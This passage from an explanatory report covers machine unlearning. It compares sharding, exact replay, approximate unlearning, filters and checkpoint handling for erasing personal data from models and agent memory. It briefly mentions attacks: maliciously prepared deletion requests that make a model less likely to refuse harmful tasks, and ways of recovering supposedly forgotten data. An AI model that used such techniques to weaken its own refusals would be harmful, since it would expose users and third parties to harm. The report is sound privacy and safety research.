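SISA, a method Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces the work by dividing the data into shards. Suppose the shop splits a million complaints into 20 shards of 50,000. It trains a separate model on each shard and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. To remove one complaint, it retrains only the model for that shard on the remaining 49,999, which repeats just 5% of the training.

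Sharding saves less retraining as requests accumulate. Twenty requests spread at random fall into about 13 of the 20 shards, and the shop has to retrain the model for each of those shards. Sharding also has drawbacks even if nobody asks for a deletion, because each model learns from a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it weaker, and the shop has to run 20 models for every answer.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a way to delete a record from a single model by replaying part of its training. During the original training, the software logs the order of the examples, the random numbers and the size of each step, and saves checkpoints. To delete a record, it goes back to the last checkpoint before the model first used that record and repeats the training from there, replacing the record with an empty example that has no effect on the parameters.

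Abdullah X tested this on three models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In every test, all the resulting parameters matched those from a separate run of the same procedure, bit for bit. The guarantee covers only removal from the additional training that Abdullah X gave these models, not from what they had learned before. It also requires the developer to have kept the log from the beginning.

The replay saved very little time. For the largest model, Abdullah X deleted 1,013 of 20,256 records, chosen at random. The original training had taken 3,183 seconds and the replay took 3,136, a saving of 1.5%, because one of the deleted records had appeared almost at the start. On average, *m* records at random positions divide a training run into *m* + 1 equal stretches, and the replay can skip only the first. It therefore repeats about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the training, even with a checkpoint in the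 ideal place. Here is how that compares with the 20 shards:

| Records to delete, spread at random | Training repeated with 20 shards | Training repeated by replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 203 | almost 100% | 99.5% |

Replay takes less computation when the deleted records come late in training. When Abdullah X deleted 203 records from the later part of a smaller model's training, the software had to repeat 41% of the steps. A company can also collect deletion requests and retrain once for all of them, but the law limits how long it can wait.

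Exact removal does not guarantee that the model behaves differently. Abdullah X removed 400 of 4,000 training examples about invented authors from a model, and its scores on questions about those examples hardly changed. The model may have learned little from them in the first place, but Abdullah X did not test it before training on the examples, so we cannot tell whether this explains the result.

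The shop can avoid most of this expense by never training the model on complaints. If the agent instead looks up old complaints in a database, the shop can delete the customer's record there, and the model's parameters never contain it.

### Approximate unlearning

Developers who cannot afford to retrain a model can instead train the finished one a little further, so that it does worse on the data it should forget but keeps its performance on other data. This method, called approximate unlearning, usually comes without proof that the data's influence is gone.

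A simple version, gradient ascent, reverses the training step for the unwanted examples, so that the model's error on them grows. If developers take this too far, the model gets worse at writing in general. A method called NPO makes smaller changes for an example as the model becomes less likely to reproduce it. RMU moves the model's internal signals for unwanted topics towards a random pattern while keeping those for other topics steady. According to Xu and colleagues, RMU lowered a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology and hacking while largely preserving its general knowledge.

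How well an unlearning method scores depends on what the test measures. Xu and colleagues cite a comparison in which RMU suppressed memorised text more than a variant of NPO but scored lower overall because it made the model less useful. Tests of general ability can also miss damage to knowledge closely related to the deleted data. For example, removing one customer's address might make the model worse at answering questions about her street.

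Few experiments have tried to clear both a model and an agent's memory. *Agentic Unlearning* proposes a method for doing so, and Xu and colleagues report its results on 100 medical questions. Afterwards, the agent's memory search returned none of the deleted entries, and an attack meant to detect which questions the model had trained on did little better than chance. But the model answered 73% of the questions correctly, the same share as before, possibly because it knew the answers from other medical texts. That would be a failure only if the aim was to remove the knowledge itself, not just certain records.

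### Blocking an answer without removing the knowledge

The shop could also add a filter that blocks any answer containing the customer's name. OpenAI offered Max Schrems something similar after its model got his birthday wrong. A filter is easy to add and works immediately, but it leaves the model itself unchanged.

Instructing the model to forget something is weaker still. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) gives an example in which a user's mortgage payment schedule changed, and the researchers deleted the later message, which gave the new schedule. The model still answered "Every other week", the new schedule, when they handled the deletion only through the prompt, but it answered "Weekly", as the remaining messages implied, when they edited or rebuilt the stored conversation. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration.

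Unlearning can also block information rather than remove it. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tried to make an eight-billion-parameter Llama model forget real people. They measured how often it still named the person, and how often indirect questions using nicknames, descriptions or other languages brought the information back. The last column shows how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text.

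| Method | Answers that name the person | Information recovered by indirect questions | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not reported | 64% | none |
| ERUF (the researchers' own) | 1% | 20% | none |
| OPT-OUT | 50% | 54% | 1% |
| SimNPO | 73% | 75% | 1% |
| LUNAR | 56% | 70% | 33% |
| ReGLU | 2% | 72% | 51% |

After ReGLU, indirect questions recovered slightly more from the model than they had from the untouched version, and the model's ordinary writing was much worse, although ReGLU had worked almost as well as ERUF when judged by the names alone. ERUF did much better overall, but its inventors ran the comparison and did not adapt the other methods to these questions. They do not claim that ERUF deletes anything irreversibly. It stores its changes in a small set of added parameters, and as long as these remain separate, removing them restores the original model.

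Other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten information by asking a model the same question many times, training it briefly on related text, or rounding its parameters to save memory. Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that unlearning can create new risks. Someone with both the old and new versions of a model can compare them to learn what the developer removed. Maliciously prepared deletion requests can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful tasks.

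Retraining might not stop ChatGPT from repeating the invented accusation against Arve Hjalmar Holmen, but a filter could. The customer's operation really happened, and she wants the information about it deleted, so a filter is at best a stopgap while the shop works on removing it.

### When one request depends on another

Tests of unlearning often delete randomly chosen records, although people's deletion requests are not random. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) study two ways requests can depend on one another. Requests are adaptive if people make them in response to earlier changes in the model, and collective if people coordinate them.

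In one example, a company updates its model after every deletion request. Alice sees no reason to ask for deletion until, several updates later, the model starts repeating her personal information, but she can still make a request then. Bob deals with a different company, which collects requests for a limited time, processes them together and then publishes the model for download. The model starts revealing his information only after the company has processed everyone else's requests. By then he has missed the deadline, and the company cannot recall the published copies. A developer could reduce this risk by opening a second round of requests after the first update, before publishing the model.

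Adaptive requests also weaken the guarantee of sharding. Suppose the shop's model reveals the customer's operation, and ten other customers are alarmed and have their own complaints deleted. The shop then removes her complaint and retrains the affected models. Her complaint still influences the result, because without it the other ten would have stayed in. Cianfarani and Cohen cite Gupta and colleagues, who proved that SISA's guarantee fails in such cases and showed how to repair it with differential privacy. This technique adds random noise to limit how much anyone can learn about a single record, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

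Coordinated requests mainly affect how well the model works. If a guild of romance authors voted to have all its members' books removed from a model, the model's writing could suffer far more than from the same number of random deletions. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that such gaps exist in a simplified setting, and in experiments with image classifiers, well-chosen deletions did clearly more damage than random ones. They assume that the people requesting deletion want to harm the model as much as possible, so the results describe the worst case. People exercising a right don't have to keep the model accurate, and a company that relies on a few groups for its data has to expect them to leave together.

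### Checkpoints that bring deleted data back

The checkpoints that let the shop undo an agent's mistakes can also bring back deleted data. Suppose the shop erases the customer's data on Monday, and on Wednesday the agent damages the complaints database. The shop restores Sunday's checkpoint, which brings back her complaint, the note about her surgery and the summary. The agent may then read the note and write it into new records before anybody notices.

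Replaying a model's training involves the same conflict. Replay needs old checkpoints, but every checkpoint saved after the model first trained on the customer's complaint is influenced by it. Abdullah X removes deleted records from the replay data but does not claim to erase them from backups, caches or checkpoints. The log also keeps a list of record numbers, which could identify people.

The simplest remedy is an expiry date. If the shop deletes every checkpoint after 30 days, the customer's data disappears from all of them within 30 days of her request. The shop then has less time to undo mistakes, since it cannot restore anything older. Under such a rule, PocketOS, whose newest backup at first seemed to be three months old, would have had no backup to restore. The shop can keep a small action log for longer, with the refund's key, amount and date but without the text of the complaint,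 so that the agent can still check whether it has already paid the refund.

Alternatively, the shop can encrypt each customer's data with a separate key. When a customer asks for erasure, the shop destroys her key and any backups of it, which makes every encrypted copy of her data unreadable, including those in old checkpoints. The keys must be stored outside the checkpoints, or restoring a checkpoint would bring the key back too. They also need backups, because losing a key by accident would make that customer's data permanently unreadable. Destroying a key does not erase data the agent has already decrypted and copied elsewhere. A weekly summary of 50 complaints belongs to no single customer, so the shop would have to rebuild it after an erasure request or leave personal details out from the start.

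A shop that keeps its checkpoints readable has to repeat its deletions after every restoration. It should restore the data while the agent is halted, repeat the deletions, rebuild the summaries and the search index, and only then let the agent continue. This slows recovery when the shop is in a hurry to reopen. The shop also has to keep its list of deletions longer than its oldest checkpoint, and even if the list holds only random customer codes, the shop must be able to match them to the restored records.

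Saleh and colleagues tested a related safeguard, a filter that stores a scrambled fingerprint of each deleted value and blocks that value from being saved again. It kept exact copies from returning to the agent's memory, but it cannot detect the same fact in other words or remove copies that are already there.

The shop may well leave deletion to an agent, and if the agent thoroughly erases the wrong customer's data, the mistake can't be undone. The shop could first block all access to the data, wait a few days while a person checks the request, and then erase it. The GDPR's usual one-month deadline leaves time for this delay, but the data still exists in the meantime.
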